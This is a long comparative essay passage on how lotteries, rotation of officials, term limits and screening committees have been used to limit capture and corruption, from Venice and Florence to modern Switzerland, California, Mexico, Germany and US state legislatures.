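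Other officials shared the doge's authority, and many of them served short terms. For example, the senior ministers who prepared government business served staggered six-month terms and could not return for another six months. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) argues that the oaths, term limits and divided powers were self-enforcing because the nobles had their own reasons to watch one another.

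### Old men as a substitute for a term limit

The electors also tended to choose old men. The 75 doges elected under the ten-round procedure served 6.85 years on average, compared with 11.35 years for the 43 before 1268. Smith, Crowley and Lequizamon (2018), in *Long Live the King?*, describe death as an informal term limit that even a powerful ruler cannot set aside. The electors could vary the expected length of a reign by choosing an older or younger man. They seem to have preferred younger men in wartime, when an old doge could be a poor choice for a campaign. In the 1640s the Senate gave the elderly Francesco Erizzo command of the fleet against the Ottomans, and he died before he could sail.

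It is less clear that the ten rounds caused the change. In *It's a Doges' Life*, Merelo found that reigns became shorter from 1329, some sixty years after the procedure began. By then the nobles had largely closed the Great Council to new families, a process that started in 1297. He suggests that with fewer families competing, each could expect its turn fairly soon if reigns were short, so waiting was safer than staging a coup. Both motives may have played a part. Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 doges came from families already on the council in 1297, so the pool of candidates stayed narrow.

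Marino Faliero was about seventy when the electors chose him as doge in 1354. Within months he joined a plot, with commoners among its leaders, to overthrow the nobles and rule as a prince. Neither his age nor the careful election had kept out a man willing to overthrow the state. He failed because he needed accomplices, some of whom informed on the plot, and because the Council of Ten, a court he did not control, could act against him within days. It had him beheaded in April 1355.

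Francesco Foscari was only about fifty when he was elected doge in 1423. The 41 electors were still voting on candidates one at a time, and he received 17 approvals in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth. Critics claimed that his supporters had first backed a man nobody wanted, which drove other electors towards Foscari, and had then suddenly switched to Foscari themselves. The Venetians later had electors vote on all the candidates at once, which removed the reason for this trick. Foscari held office for 34 years, longer than any other doge, until the Council of Ten forced him to abdicate in 1457. He died a few days later. Only one later doge served as long as twenty years.

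### The Council of Ten

The council that removed both men began as a temporary body. The nobles created it in 1310 to investigate a failed coup by the noble Bajamonte Tiepolo and his allies, and made it permanent in 1335, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ten, Council of*. Its ten elected members served for one year and sat with the doge and his six councillors. Three of the ten took turns leading it each month.

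These rules did not limit what the council as a whole could do. By the middle of the fifteenth century it also handled diplomacy, military operations and secret affairs, and it later gained control of much of the state's finances. From 1539 three of its members ran a secret police as inquisitors of state. For serious cases the Ten added members, at first twenty and later fifteen, according to History Walks Venice's *Consiglio dei Dieci*. These members also served for a year and then had to sit out a year, but in the early period the Ten chose them.

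The Great Council eventually took over the election of the extra members. In 1582, when many nobles resented the Ten's power, the Great Council refused to confirm any of the fifteen candidates. The extra members' one-year terms ran out, so the nobles did not have to put anyone on trial or pass a law against them. Much the same circle of nobles continued to govern Venice.

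## Florence: drawing names from a pool of approved candidates

From 1328 the Florentines chose their government by lot every two months, but only from men whom a committee had already approved. They voted first and then drew from the approved names for years, whereas the Venetians alternated lots and votes within each election of a doge. Anyone who controlled the vote, or the bags that held the names, could control Florence without tampering with the draws.

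From 1343 the Signoria, the governing board, had eight priors, two from each quarter of the city, and a head called the *gonfaloniere di giustizia*, or standard-bearer of justice. It proposed laws, discussed them with two advisory colleges and put them to larger councils. The Florentines filled the colleges by lot as well.

The system grew out of Florence's war with Castruccio Castracani of Lucca. In 1326 the Florentines were losing, and they made a foreign prince, Charles of Calabria, lord of their city. Castruccio and Charles both died in the autumn of 1328. The leading families knew that their own feuds had made a foreign lord seem necessary, and they wanted a way to share power peacefully. Thirteen men, nearly all from those families, wrote a new electoral law, and the councils passed it on 8 December. In the preface to *I Consigli della Repubblica fiorentina* (De Angelis, 2000), an edition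 of the councils' records, the historian John Najemy calls it the most important electoral law in the republic's history.

### From nomination to office

Najemy describes the original rules, and Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, a guide to the surviving records of the draws, explains how they worked in later practice:

1. A small group nominated citizens for the three highest offices and could name as many as it liked. Candidates had to belong to a guild.
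2. A larger committee voted in secret on each name. This vote was the *squittino*, or scrutiny, and a candidate needed two thirds of the votes.
3. Officials put slips with the approved names into bags, with separate bags for the different offices. They kept the results secret and locked the bags in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce.
4. Every two months they took the chest of bags to the Signoria's palace, where a notary drew names in front of the outgoing government. This was the *tratta*, or draw.
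5. They then checked whether each man drawn was free to serve. Temporary bars called *divieti* excluded anyone who had held office too recently or had a close relative in office. Officials also passed over men who were too young, away from the city or behind with their taxes. They went on drawing until they had filled every seat.
6. The new Signoria served for two months.

The divieti stopped a family from holding consecutive terms, and two-month terms gave officeholders little time to become entrenched or to learn the job. Roberto Ridolfi, a biographer of Machiavelli, complained that the lot regularly gave power to men without experience or ability, and that they left office before they had gained any.

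Najemy thinks the secrecy was a large part of the system's success. A man learned that he had passed the scrutiny only when his name was drawn, so every ambitious citizen could hope to be chosen in the next draw. Because officials had to keep drawing from each set of bags until it was empty, everyone approved would eventually get his turn. No faction among the approved had to fear permanent exclusion, so each had less reason to fight.

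The same rules produced the narrowest ruling class the republic had known. In a city of perhaps 100,000 people, seven families held almost 14% of the seats in the Signoria between the end of 1328 and August 1342, and 97 families held three quarters of them. Yet according to Najemy, this government met less opposition than any before it, because the draw made the chance to hold office look more widely shared than it was.

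The ruling group soon used its position to cut its own taxes. Charles had introduced the *estimo*, a direct tax on each citizen's total wealth, assessed by foreign judges. On 13 February 1329 the councils rejected a proposal to abolish the tax. A week later the Signoria reorganised the councils and gave seats to its own members, to the two colleges and to the heads of the twelve major guilds. The ruling group already controlled the selection of all these men, because in January it had taken away the guilds' right to elect their own heads. On 28 February the new councils abolished the tax. The historian Bernardino Barbadoro believed that the Signoria had reorganised the councils for this purpose. Najemy says that nobody can prove this from the surviving records, but that the dates support it.

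### The men who filled the bags

The Signoria and its allies could influence the result before a draw in several ways, such as packing the committee that voted on the candidates or putting off a new scrutiny when the existing bags suited them. The Florentines aimed to hold a scrutiny about every five years, but the timing was a political decision.

The most useful power belonged to the *accoppiatori*, the officials who sorted the approved names into bags. As early as the 1340s they sometimes selected among the candidates before the draw. From about 1387 they also kept a *borsellino*, or little bag, for men whom the government particularly trusted. Three of the eight priors were drawn from it, half of those from the major guilds. According to Brown University, the records show a trace of this selection, since officials had to draw fewer names from the little bag than from the ordinary one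 before they found a man who could serve. The accoppiatori had evidently avoided choosing men whom the divieti would exclude.

A little interference of this kind can decide the result. Suppose the scrutiny approved 200 men, 80 of them supporters of the ruling group, and a notary drew nine. Leaving aside the quotas for districts and guilds, the group would win a majority about a quarter of the time. If the accoppiatori left out 100 of its opponents, the bag would hold 80 supporters and 20 opponents. The same honest draw would then give the group a majority more than 98% of the time.

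By the 1420s some citizens thought the offices mattered less than they seemed to. Friends told Giovanni Cavalcanti, who sat in the government's councils, that the city's real rulers did their work "more at dinners and in studies than in the Palazzo", and that most officeholders had no share in it. Witt (1976) notes in *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407* that most modern historians accept this description of the whole period from 1382 to 1434.

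### The Medici after 1434

In September 1433 the ruling faction, led by Rinaldo degli Albizzi, banished its opponent Cosimo de' Medici. The faction relied on the bags of approved names to keep its friends in office, but the draw in August 1434 produced a Signoria that took Cosimo's side. The new Signoria summoned an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission with wide powers. The commission recalled Cosimo on 29 September and then exiled Albizzi, whose faction lost control of the city.

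The Medici left less to chance by holding a new scrutiny, making up new bags and relying on the accoppiatori. In many years the accoppiatori filled the Signoria *a mano* ("by hand"), putting only a few names of their own choosing into the bags, so that the draw amounted to an appointment. Rubinstein (1997), in *The government of Florence under the Medici (1434 to 1494)*, traces how the family gradually built up these controls over sixty years.

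Most of the outward forms survived. A notary still drew names, priors still served for two months, and the Medici themselves seldom held office. Short terms probably helped the family, because a prior had no time to build his own following, while they kept control of the accoppiatori. In 1480, two years after conspirators tried to kill Lorenzo de' Medici and killed his brother, a new Council of Seventy took over some of the Signoria's powers.

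The Florentines expelled the Medici in November 1494, during a French invasion. In December they created a Great Council of more than 3,000 members, and from May 1495 it elected the Signoria through electors who could not take the offices. This government was much broader than the one before it, and it gave up the old draws. When a Spanish army helped the Medici return in 1512, they brought the draws back, with their own party in control of the elections. They abolished the Signoria in 1532.

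After the draws ended, earlier scrutinies still decided who could sit in the Great Council, because a man qualified only if he or a close relative had once been drawn for one of the three highest offices. Rubinstein concluded that the elite kept a decisive voice even after 1494, according to a review of Najemy's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*.

Selection by lot is only as independent as the people who decide which names go into the draw. In Florence the accoppiatori decided this, so even an honest draw could produce the government they wanted. This weakness still matters because several modern reformers have proposed or adopted the same combination of screening and lot.

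### The Swiss proposal to draw judges by lot

In November 2021 the Swiss voted on whether to choose the judges of their Federal Supreme Court by lot. Parliament elects these judges for six-year terms and shares the seats among the parties in proportion to their support. In practice, a candidate needs to belong to a party, and no one without a party has won a seat since 1943. The parties also expect their judges to pay them a yearly contribution, which can reach 20,000 francs.

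Under the proposal, anyone could have applied to become a judge. An independent committee of experts would have admitted the candidates who were professionally and personally qualified to a draw for each vacancy. Those drawn would have served until five years after the normal retirement age without having to seek re-election.

Anne Sanders and Elisabeth Faltinat defend this method for choosing judges in *Independent Selection of Judges via Competence Evaluation and Lot* (Verfassungsblog, 2021). A committee would examine the candidates and keep out incompetent ones, perhaps more reliably than a system that requires party membership. The draw would then prevent the committee, and any politician who had influenced it, from choosing the winner.

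Drawing a name from a pool of approved candidates reduces the value of a favour. A party leader who controls the appointment of a judge can promise a loyal lawyer the job. If a committee approves ten candidates and one is drawn by lot, a committee member can promise at most one chance in ten. A judge chosen by lot also owes less to the selectors, who approved nine other people for the same post. To be sure of the result, selectors have to fill the whole list with allies, which is harder to do and easier to notice, provided that the standards are public and enough qualified people apply.

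The Swiss government and parliament objected that a draw could pass over the best candidate and would weaken the judges' democratic legitimacy. They also pointed out that parliament had re-elected every judge, so the threat to judges' independence was remote. Sanders and Faltinat answer that having to stand for re-election can itself influence a judge, and that parliament could stop re-electing every judge.

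The first objection depends on how well a committee can rank good candidates. The draw throws away useful knowledge if the committee can reliably tell the best candidate from the fifth best, but little is lost if the order near the top mostly reflects guesswork or politics. Even then, the committee has to be independent and produce a long list. Sanders and Faltinat warn that a shorter list gives the committee more influence and makes it more tempting to influence the committee.

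Voters rejected the proposal by 68% to 32%, and Swissinfo's *Reform of election system for Swiss top judges thrown out* reports that no canton supported it. The Swiss case therefore provides an argument for the mixed design but no evidence of how it would perform.

### California's redistricting commission

Since 2010, California has used a mixed design to choose its Citizens Redistricting Commission, which draws the boundaries of electoral districts. Politicians who draw their own districts can choose their own voters. The commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members who belong to neither party. The state constitution, reproduced in Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019), says the selection process is meant to make the commission independent of the legislature.

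For the 2020 commission, the pool shrank as follows:

| Stage | Who decided | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | – | 2,003 |
| First review | Panel of three state auditors | 120 |
| Interviews | The same panel | 60 |
| 24 strikes | Four leaders of the legislature | 36, then 35 after one withdrew |
| Random draw | State Auditor | 8 commissioners |
| Final choice from the remaining pool | The first 8 commissioners | 6 more, making 14 |

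The 60 finalists formed three groups of twenty: Democrats, Republicans and others. The *2021 California Code* (Justia, 2021) allows the majority and minority leaders of each house to strike up to two people each from every group. The draw then takes three Democrats, three Republicans and two others. Two leaders from one party can therefore remove at most four of the other party's twenty finalists, and they cannot add anyone. They have far less control than the accoppiatori, who could choose which names stayed in.

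Even a limited number of strikes can change a small pool. Casellas, Minta and Grose (2020) found in *The California Citizens Redistricting Commission* that the auditors had raised the Latino share from 13% of completed applications to 23% of finalists. The leaders then struck seven of the fourteen Latino finalists. They held no open meetings about the strikes and reported them to the State Auditor in a memo, so outsiders could not tell who had removed whom, or why.

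According to Capitol Weekly, Jonathan Stein of the campaign group Common Cause calculated that the draw still had a 90.4% chance of picking at least one Latino commissioner, but it picked none. This was partly bad luck, though the strikes had made it more likely. The first eight commissioners could partly correct the result in the last stage, because the law required them to consider the state's diversity when they chose the other six. Casellas and colleagues recommended making the strikes more transparent or abolishing them.

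In 2025 California's politicians bypassed the commission without changing how its pool was chosen. Texas Republicans had redrawn their state's congressional districts to gain seats, and the Democrats who controlled California's legislature responded with a map that favoured their own party. Using it required a constitutional amendment, which voters approved that November as Proposition 50. Careful selection had protected the commission's members from capture, but a majority of voters could still limit its powers. The legislature's map replaced the commission's congressional districts for the elections of 2026, 2028 and 2030. The commission's districts for the state legislature stayed in force, and it is due to draw congressional districts again after the 2030 census.

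### Mexico's judicial elections

On 1 June 2025 Mexicans elected 881 federal judges, after a constitutional reform replaced appointment and competitive examinations with popular votes. Supporters said the reform would reduce nepotism and corruption. Officials drew lots at two stages, and the choice of candidates was the more important one for the courts' independence.

The first draw decided which judges would face election first. In October 2024 Mexico's Senate selected half of the posts on the circuit and district courts for the 2025 vote, leaving the rest for later. Canal del Congreso (2025), the Mexican congress's television channel, reported that vacancies and planned retirements counted towards the half in each circuit and that the remainder were chosen by lot. If the draw was fair, it at least kept senators from picking the judges they most wanted to remove.

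The candidates came from three committees of five lawyers, one each for the executive, the legislature and the judiciary. Each committee had to decide who was eligible, shortlist the best ten for each post on the highest courts and the best six for each lower post, and then draw lots to reach the number of candidates its branch could nominate. *Las elecciones judiciales federales* (2026), from a study by legal researchers at Mexico's national university, shows how differently the three committees applied the eligibility rules:

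| Committee | Applicants | Declared eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | More than 18,000 | 59.7% |
| Legislature | Just under 11,000 | 99.3% |
| Judiciary | 3,805 | 27.5% |

The governing party, Morena, held the presidency and, with its allies, a large majority in congress, so it could choose the members of two of the three committees. An opposition senator, Ricardo Anaya, accused the executive's committee of picking 39 loyalists one by one before the draw, according to Político MX (2025). The rules gave outsiders little means of checking his claim. Ordinary citizens could not challenge candidates, and the executive's committee had not said how it would score applicants.

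The screening for competence was also weak. Election observers from the Organization of American States (OEA, 2025) found that some of the executive committee's interviews lasted less than ten minutes. Only the judiciary's committee planned a written examination, and it never held one. That committee stopped work in January 2025, when judges hearing challenges to the reform ordered a halt. The other two committees continued.

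The electoral tribunal then told the Senate to finish the judiciary's selection. The committee's members resigned, and on 30 January the Senate drew lots among the people the committee had found eligible, without assessing who was suitable. Plaza de Armas' *Realiza Senado sorteo de aspirantes de PJF* reported that most posts had too few applicants to need a draw. The Supreme Court refused to approve the list, but the Senate sent it to the electoral authority, and the candidates appeared on the ballot as the judiciary's nominees.

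About 13% of voters took part. The executive's committee had nominated six of the nine justices elected to the Supreme Court. The other three were sitting justices whom the previous president, also from Morena, had appointed, and they were on the ballot without going through a draw. All nine also appeared on *acordeones*, lists of whom to vote for that parties and local governments had allegedly handed out. The OEA observers saw reasonable grounds to doubt the new court's independence from the executive. The draw could do little to prevent any of this, because it took place after the committees had chosen the names and before the campaign.

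A further reform in June 2026 fixed part of the problem. Garrigues' *Mexico* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the three committees must now use common criteria and knowledge examinations, under a commission made up of one coordinator from each. The next judicial elections moved from 2027 to 2028. But two of the three coordinators will come from the committees of the executive and the legislature, and the final lists are shorter, with each committee picking four people per post and a draw reducing them to two. If a committee includes two allies among the four, the chance that at least one is drawn is about 83%, compared with 38% for two allies in a list of ten.

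## Moving officials between posts to prevent bribery

In June 1998 the German government told all federal agencies to try rotating staff to protect against bribery. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Federal Government Directive concerning the Prevention of Corruption in the Federal Administration* (1998) made rotation an aim for staff whose work was particularly vulnerable to corruption, and for their supervisors. Agencies had to set a length of service for these posts but could choose the number of years.

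The more specific version that replaced it, the *Richtlinie der Bundesregierung zur Korruptionsprävention in der Bundesverwaltung* (2004), normally limits staff to five years in areas exposed to corruption. An agency that keeps someone longer must record its reasons.

### How well German agencies keep to five years

The interior ministry's report for 2020, *Integrität in der Bundesverwaltung* (2021), gives these figures:

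| | Ministries and other top authorities | Subordinate agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in exposed work | 13,122 | 54,442 |
| Known to have stayed more than five years | 1,070 | 13,498 |
| Of these, covered by documented safeguards | 816 | 9,248 |

More than a fifth of the staff in exposed work had passed the five-year mark. The true share is probably higher, because the totals in the first row include staff from authorities that could not count such people. Only 13 of the 23 top authorities and about half of the subordinate agencies had good enough records to do so.

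Staying longer does not in itself break the rule, but the ministry expects agencies that cannot rotate someone to compensate, for example by supervising them more closely or having a second person check their decisions. About 4,500 of the people who had stayed longer had no such safeguard documented. A Bundestag paper criticizes the directive for being purely internal, carrying no fines and not being subject to effective outside control.

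None of this shows whether rotation reduces bribery. Federal agencies opened new corruption investigations against 21 of their roughly 539,000 employees in 2020, but that figure includes only cases that somebody noticed. Comparing the years before and after a reform does not help much either, because governments usually act after a scandal, and the scandal itself makes people more careful.

### A bribery game with and without rotation

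For these reasons Klaus Abbink, an economist then at the University of Bonn, tested rotation in a laboratory. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, used a game in which half the players acted as firms and half as public officials. The instructions never mentioned bribery and called them only "player 1" and "player 2". They played for talers, which they could exchange for cash at the end. Each round went as follows:

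1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers. Making an offer cost the firm a fee of 2 talers, even if the official refused.
2. If the official accepted, the firm paid the amount offered and the official received three times as much.
3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk of discovery. If that happened, both players lost everything they had earned and had to stop playing.
4. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm. The favour cost each of the other 16 people in the session 3 talers.

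A bribe of 6 talers gave the two players equal earnings if the official returned the favour:

| | Firm earns | Official earns | Each of the 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| No bribe, favour | 56 | 30 | −3 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, favour | 48 | 48 | −3 |

A corrupt deal gave the firm and the official 12 talers more each than an honest round, while the other participants lost 48 talers between them. But the firm had to pay the bribe first and could not enforce the deal. Whatever the size of the bribe, the official earned 6 talers more by keeping it and deciding honestly, so a selfish official who met the firm only once would never decide in the firm's favour. A firm that expected this would not offer a bribe.

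An official who meets the same firm repeatedly gains 6 talers in a round by cheating it, but loses 12 talers in every later round if the firm then stops paying. Returning the favour is therefore worthwhile as long as the official expects at least one more round of bribes.

In theory, even repeated dealings should not sustain bribery when both players know which round is last. If that is round 30, the official has no reason to return a favour in it, so the firm has no reason to pay then. That removes the reason to return a favour in round 29, and so on back to the start. In practice, many people trust a partner who has treated them well, and bribery depends on this kind of trust.

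Abbink and two colleagues had already run the game with 18 fixed pairs, who played each other for 30 rounds. In March 1999 Abbink ran it again with 54 new participants, mostly students, and matched firms with officials at random in every round. Players could not tell whom they were facing or whether they had met before.

| | Fixed pairs | New match every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
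| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

With rotation, the average bribe fell by 44% and the share of harmful decisions by 67%. Harmful decisions fell further because rotation affected both firms and officials. Firms offered less, and officials accepted offers about as often as before but were less likely to do what the firm wanted.

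Firms also had less opportunity to reward a helpful official. In fixed pairs, the average firm offered 3.43 talers more after a favour than after an honest decision, compared with 1.20 talers more under random matching. Although the next official was usually someone else, firms seem to have treated one official's behaviour as a clue to how the others would behave. If so, rotation should work less well in a service where bribery is already normal, because a firm that trusts officials in general does not need to know the new one.

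### How far the laboratory resembles an office

Abbink acknowledged that his design was an idealised form of rotation. The firm dealt with a new official every round and could not find out anything about that person, whereas a real firm can ask its competitors what a new inspector is like.

The German rule is much weaker than the one in the experiment. A firm that deals with the same official once a month will meet that official 60 times in five years, twice as many times as Abbink's fixed pairs met. For most of a five-year posting, the firm and the official are therefore in the same situation as the fixed pairs, which produced the most bribery. Rotation eventually ends their relationship, but only after it has had plenty of time to form. Assigning each case at random, as the Athenians did with jurors, is closer to what Abbink tested.

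Some bribery does not need a relationship between the briber and the official. Abbink's example was the choice of host cities for the Olympic Games, where bribes had influenced decisions even though a city and a committee member had no further business with each other. Rotation can be expected to help less when a single decision is larger, since one large payment can replace years of small ones. Rotation also does little about an official who was dishonest from the start and will look for new partners in the next post.

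Even a very small risk of punishment had a noticeable effect in these experiments. In the earlier study, bribery among fixed pairs fell significantly once Abbink and his colleagues added the 0.3% risk of disqualification. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds had only about a 9% chance of being caught, but stood to lose everything.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks use a very short form of rotation. In 1996, the US Federal Reserve advised them to keep employees in sensitive positions away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year, while someone else did their job. Many frauds need daily attention. A trader who hides losses has to keep inventing transactions, and a clerk who steals from one account has to move money from another before the customer notices. A stand-in who opens the post and answers the phone may discover the fraud within days.

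Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, took only four days off in 2007 while hiding enormous unauthorised bets. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed them in January 2008. Kerviel later told investigators that his reluctance to take holidays should have alerted his managers.

An office loses little expertise through compulsory leave, because the specialist comes back after two weeks. The leave works only if the stand-in does the job and the absent employee cannot manage it from home. It is better at exposing concealment than at preventing favours. A loan officer who approves a friend's loan on generous terms has nothing to cover up each day, so a stand-in may see only an ordinary file.

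### Bank examiners and auditors

Bank examiners work for the government but may spend years inside one bank, where they come to rely on its staff for information and may hope to work there later. Outside assessors placed inside AI companies could face similar pressures. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, normally replaces the lead examiner of a large bank after five years. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, covers its own staff in its *ComplianceLeitfaden Korruptionsprävention*, which includes guidance on recording how long people stay in work exposed to corruption and on reviewing whether to rotate them.

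The best evidence on changing examiners comes from a different arrangement, in which a federal agency and a state one take turns examining many American banks with state charters, on a schedule that the banks do not choose. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that the two agencies gave the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often.

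Alternating examiners exposed this difference in standards, which would have stayed hidden if each bank had always had the same examiner. Agarwal and colleagues did not find that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State agencies gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Alternation is therefore useful even when nobody is corrupt, but it also made a bank's rating depend partly on which agency examined it.

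Auditors are in a more awkward position than examiners because the company they check also pays their firm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the partner in charge of auditing a listed American company to hand over to another partner after five years, though the company can keep the same audit firm.

Researchers disagree about whether long service makes audits worse. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) studied Australian companies when rotation was not compulsory. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Carey and Simnett found no decline in quality on another common measure, unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look better. In Taiwan, Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that such adjustments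 became smaller the longer a partner had served, which suggests that experience with a client helped.

In these comparisons, length of service may not cause the difference, because companies and partners who stay together may differ in other ways from those who part. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, avoided part of this problem by studying compulsory changes of partner in China. They had records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

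The usual argument that someone new notices more can explain the new partner's first year, but not the departing partner's last year, because that partner had been looking at the same company for years. Partners probably become stricter when they know that a successor is about to read their files. If so, much of the benefit comes from the inspection at the handover, and a surprise review by another partner might achieve some of it without moving anyone.

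### What a new person does not know

Abbink's experiment left out the costs of rotation, though his paper lists several. Officials have to learn a new job after every move, and training them costs money. Officials who must do several jobs also need a broader education than those who do one job for life, and will probably expect higher salaries.

The share of officials who are still learning their jobs rises quickly as postings get shorter. If a job takes a year to learn and everyone moves every five years, about a fifth of officials will be learning at any time. If everyone moves every two years, half will. Legislatures with term limits face a similar loss of experience.

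Inexperience can also bring back the influence that rotation was meant to remove. A new examiner who does not understand a bank's trading models has to ask someone, and the people who understand them best work for the bank. If the examiner depends on their explanation, they can influence the decision without a bribe. Rotation therefore suits routine work that many people can do, such as clearing cargo or inspecting tax returns. In specialised work, an agency may do better to leave the expert in place and have a second expert check the decisions. German agencies do something close to this when they keep someone beyond five years, provided the check actually takes place.

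### How customs officers in Madagascar got round a random draw

At Madagascar's main port, official rules require customs to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, so a broker, who handles the paperwork for importers, should not be able to choose a friendly inspector. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the assignments were random.

Chalendard and colleagues looked for brokers and inspectors who were paired more often than random assignment would predict, and then examined what happened to their declarations. If ten inspectors share the work equally and a broker submits a hundred declarations, each inspector should receive about ten. If one receives thirty, chance is very unlikely to be the reason.

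These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion than the others, but the inspectors reported fraud in them less often and cleared them faster. The lost revenue came to about 3% of all taxes collected at the port, and a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of it.

Customs then handed the assignment of inspectors to an outside party. The old form of manipulation declined, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but corruption rose again once the people involved found a new way to interfere. Random assignment had given them a reason to corrupt the person or system that ran the draw. The Athenians had anticipated this problem and chose a different juror each day to hang up the tickets.

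The study also points to an advantage of random assignment. If the rules require a draw, anyone with the records can test whether it was fair, whereas a manager who assigns cases by judgement can always excuse an unusual pairing, for example by citing the inspector's special knowledge. Testing the draw is useful only if someone outside the customs service can see the records and act on them.

### When superiors sell the transfers

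Robert Wade's *The System of Administrative and Political Corruption* (1982) describes how transfers helped to keep corruption going in canal irrigation in South India. Wade found that irrigation engineers illegally raised large sums from farmers who needed water and from contractors who worked on the canals. They passed part of the money to senior officers and politicians, who controlled transfers. An engineer who wanted a profitable posting had to pay for it, and one who refused to collect money could be moved somewhere unpleasant.

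Regular rotation let the sellers sell each post more often, because it became vacant again every few years. It also gave the buyers less time to recover their money. If an engineer pays 120,000 rupees for a posting, he has to collect 2,500 rupees a month to recover it over four years, or 5,000 a month over two. Shorter postings are meant to protect the public from corrupt relationships, but they make him take more from the farmers each month.

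An honest engineer also has no illegal income with which to buy a post, so the posts with the greatest opportunities for corruption tend to go to the people most willing to use them. Farmers don't need the trust that Abbink's firms lacked, because they can assume that a new engineer has paid for his job and will take money. The engineer's superiors also have a reason to make sure the bribery continues.

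Even where nobody buys a posting, the power to transfer officials can make them obedient. Iyer and Mani (2012), in *Traveling Agents*, found that Indian politicians controlled senior civil servants by frequently transferring them between more and less important posts. Able officials faced fewer political transfers, which gave some of them a reason to invest in their skills. But officials could also get important posts by belonging to a caste that supported the politician's party. Under such a system, an official who resists an improper order may lose the post without having broken any rule, and the politician can call the move ordinary rotation.

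A government can limit this power by fixing the dates of moves in advance and assigning new posts by lot among qualified staff. A superior then cannot promise anyone a particular post or remove a stubborn official early. Such a scheme needs a minimum time in each post as well as a maximum. The German directive has only a maximum, so it does not by itself stop a superior from moving an honest official after six months. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered the central and state governments to give civil servants a fixed minimum time in each post and to set up boards of senior officials to advise on transfers. Politicians could still overrule the boards but had to record their reasons.

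## Term limits in US state legislatures

Sixteen American states limit how long their legislators may serve, and researchers have compared them with the other 34 to study what happens when experienced lawmakers have to leave. Term limits changed the kind of people in office very little, but they moved power from legislatures to governors and state agencies.

Term limits are older than the US Constitution, since the Articles of Confederation limited service in Congress. They became popular again after legislators began staying much longer. In the 1930s, more than half the members of an average state legislature were new after each election. By the 1980s, fewer than a quarter were, according to Niemi and Rulison's *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (2011). Scandals added to public anger. In Arizona, an undercover agent caught seven lawmakers, who faced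 charges including bribery and money laundering.

Twenty-one states adopted term limits in the early 1990s. Most did so through ballot initiatives, which let voters pass a measure without the legislature's agreement. Between 1997 and 2003, courts or the legislators themselves removed the limits in six states. North Dakota's voters adopted limits in 2022, which brought the number of states with limits to sixteen. Many states had also tried to limit their members of Congress, but in 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled that they had no power to do so.

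The present limits take several forms, as Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Change State Legislative Term Limits from Two to Three Consecutive Terms* sets out:

| Limit | Can a member return later? | States |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years in a row in one chamber | Yes, after a break | Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Maine, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio, South Dakota |
| 12 years in a row | Yes, after a break | Arkansas, Louisiana |
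| 8 years in each chamber | No | Missouri, North Dakota |
| 12 years in each chamber | No | Nevada |
| 12 years in total, in either chamber or both | No | California, Michigan, Oklahoma |

Some of the original limits were tighter. California and Michigan at first allowed only six years in the lower house, and most of the research describes legislatures under these early rules.

### Comparing states with and without limits

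State legislatures are the best available test of term limits because there are many of them and they are fairly similar apart from the limits. Together they have 99 chambers and more than 7,000 members. Researchers can compare a legislature before and after its limits took effect, and check whether legislatures without limits changed in the same way over the same years.

The main weakness of comparing states with and without term limits is that states chose whether to adopt them. Where voters can pass their own laws, they may also have passed tax and spending rules that weaken the legislature. Voters already unhappy with their legislature may also have been more willing to limit its members' terms. Later differences between the two groups of states could therefore have causes other than the limits.

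Apollonio and La Raja (2006), in *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures*, partly addressed this problem by their choice of states. They compared four states with term limits to four without. Two of the states without limits, Massachusetts and Washington, had passed them, but the limits were overturned before any legislator had to leave. These two states had shown the same support for limits as the four that kept them, so they make a fairer comparison than states that never adopted any.

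### The same kind of people, with different priorities

Reformers hoped that term limits would replace career politicians with ordinary citizens who served for a few years and went home. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) tested this with a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. The survey covered members' backgrounds, political views and priorities, and who had influence over legislation. Members in states with term limits had almost the same personal characteristics and ideology as members elsewhere.

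Turnover rose under term limits. In 1998, 60% of the members of Michigan's lower house were new, and a few years later 84% of its upper house were. But the newcomers were also politicians, and Niemi and Rulison report that they had at least as much experience in elected office as new members in other states. When they reached their limits, they looked for another post. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002. More than twenty senators who had reached their limit won seats in the lower house.

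Limits did not increase diversity much either. Women's share of state legislators rose from about 10% to 20% in the fifteen years before limits began, and only to about 24% in the next fifteen. In some places limits did speed up changes already under way, for example where a district's Latino population had grown but a long-serving member still held the seat.

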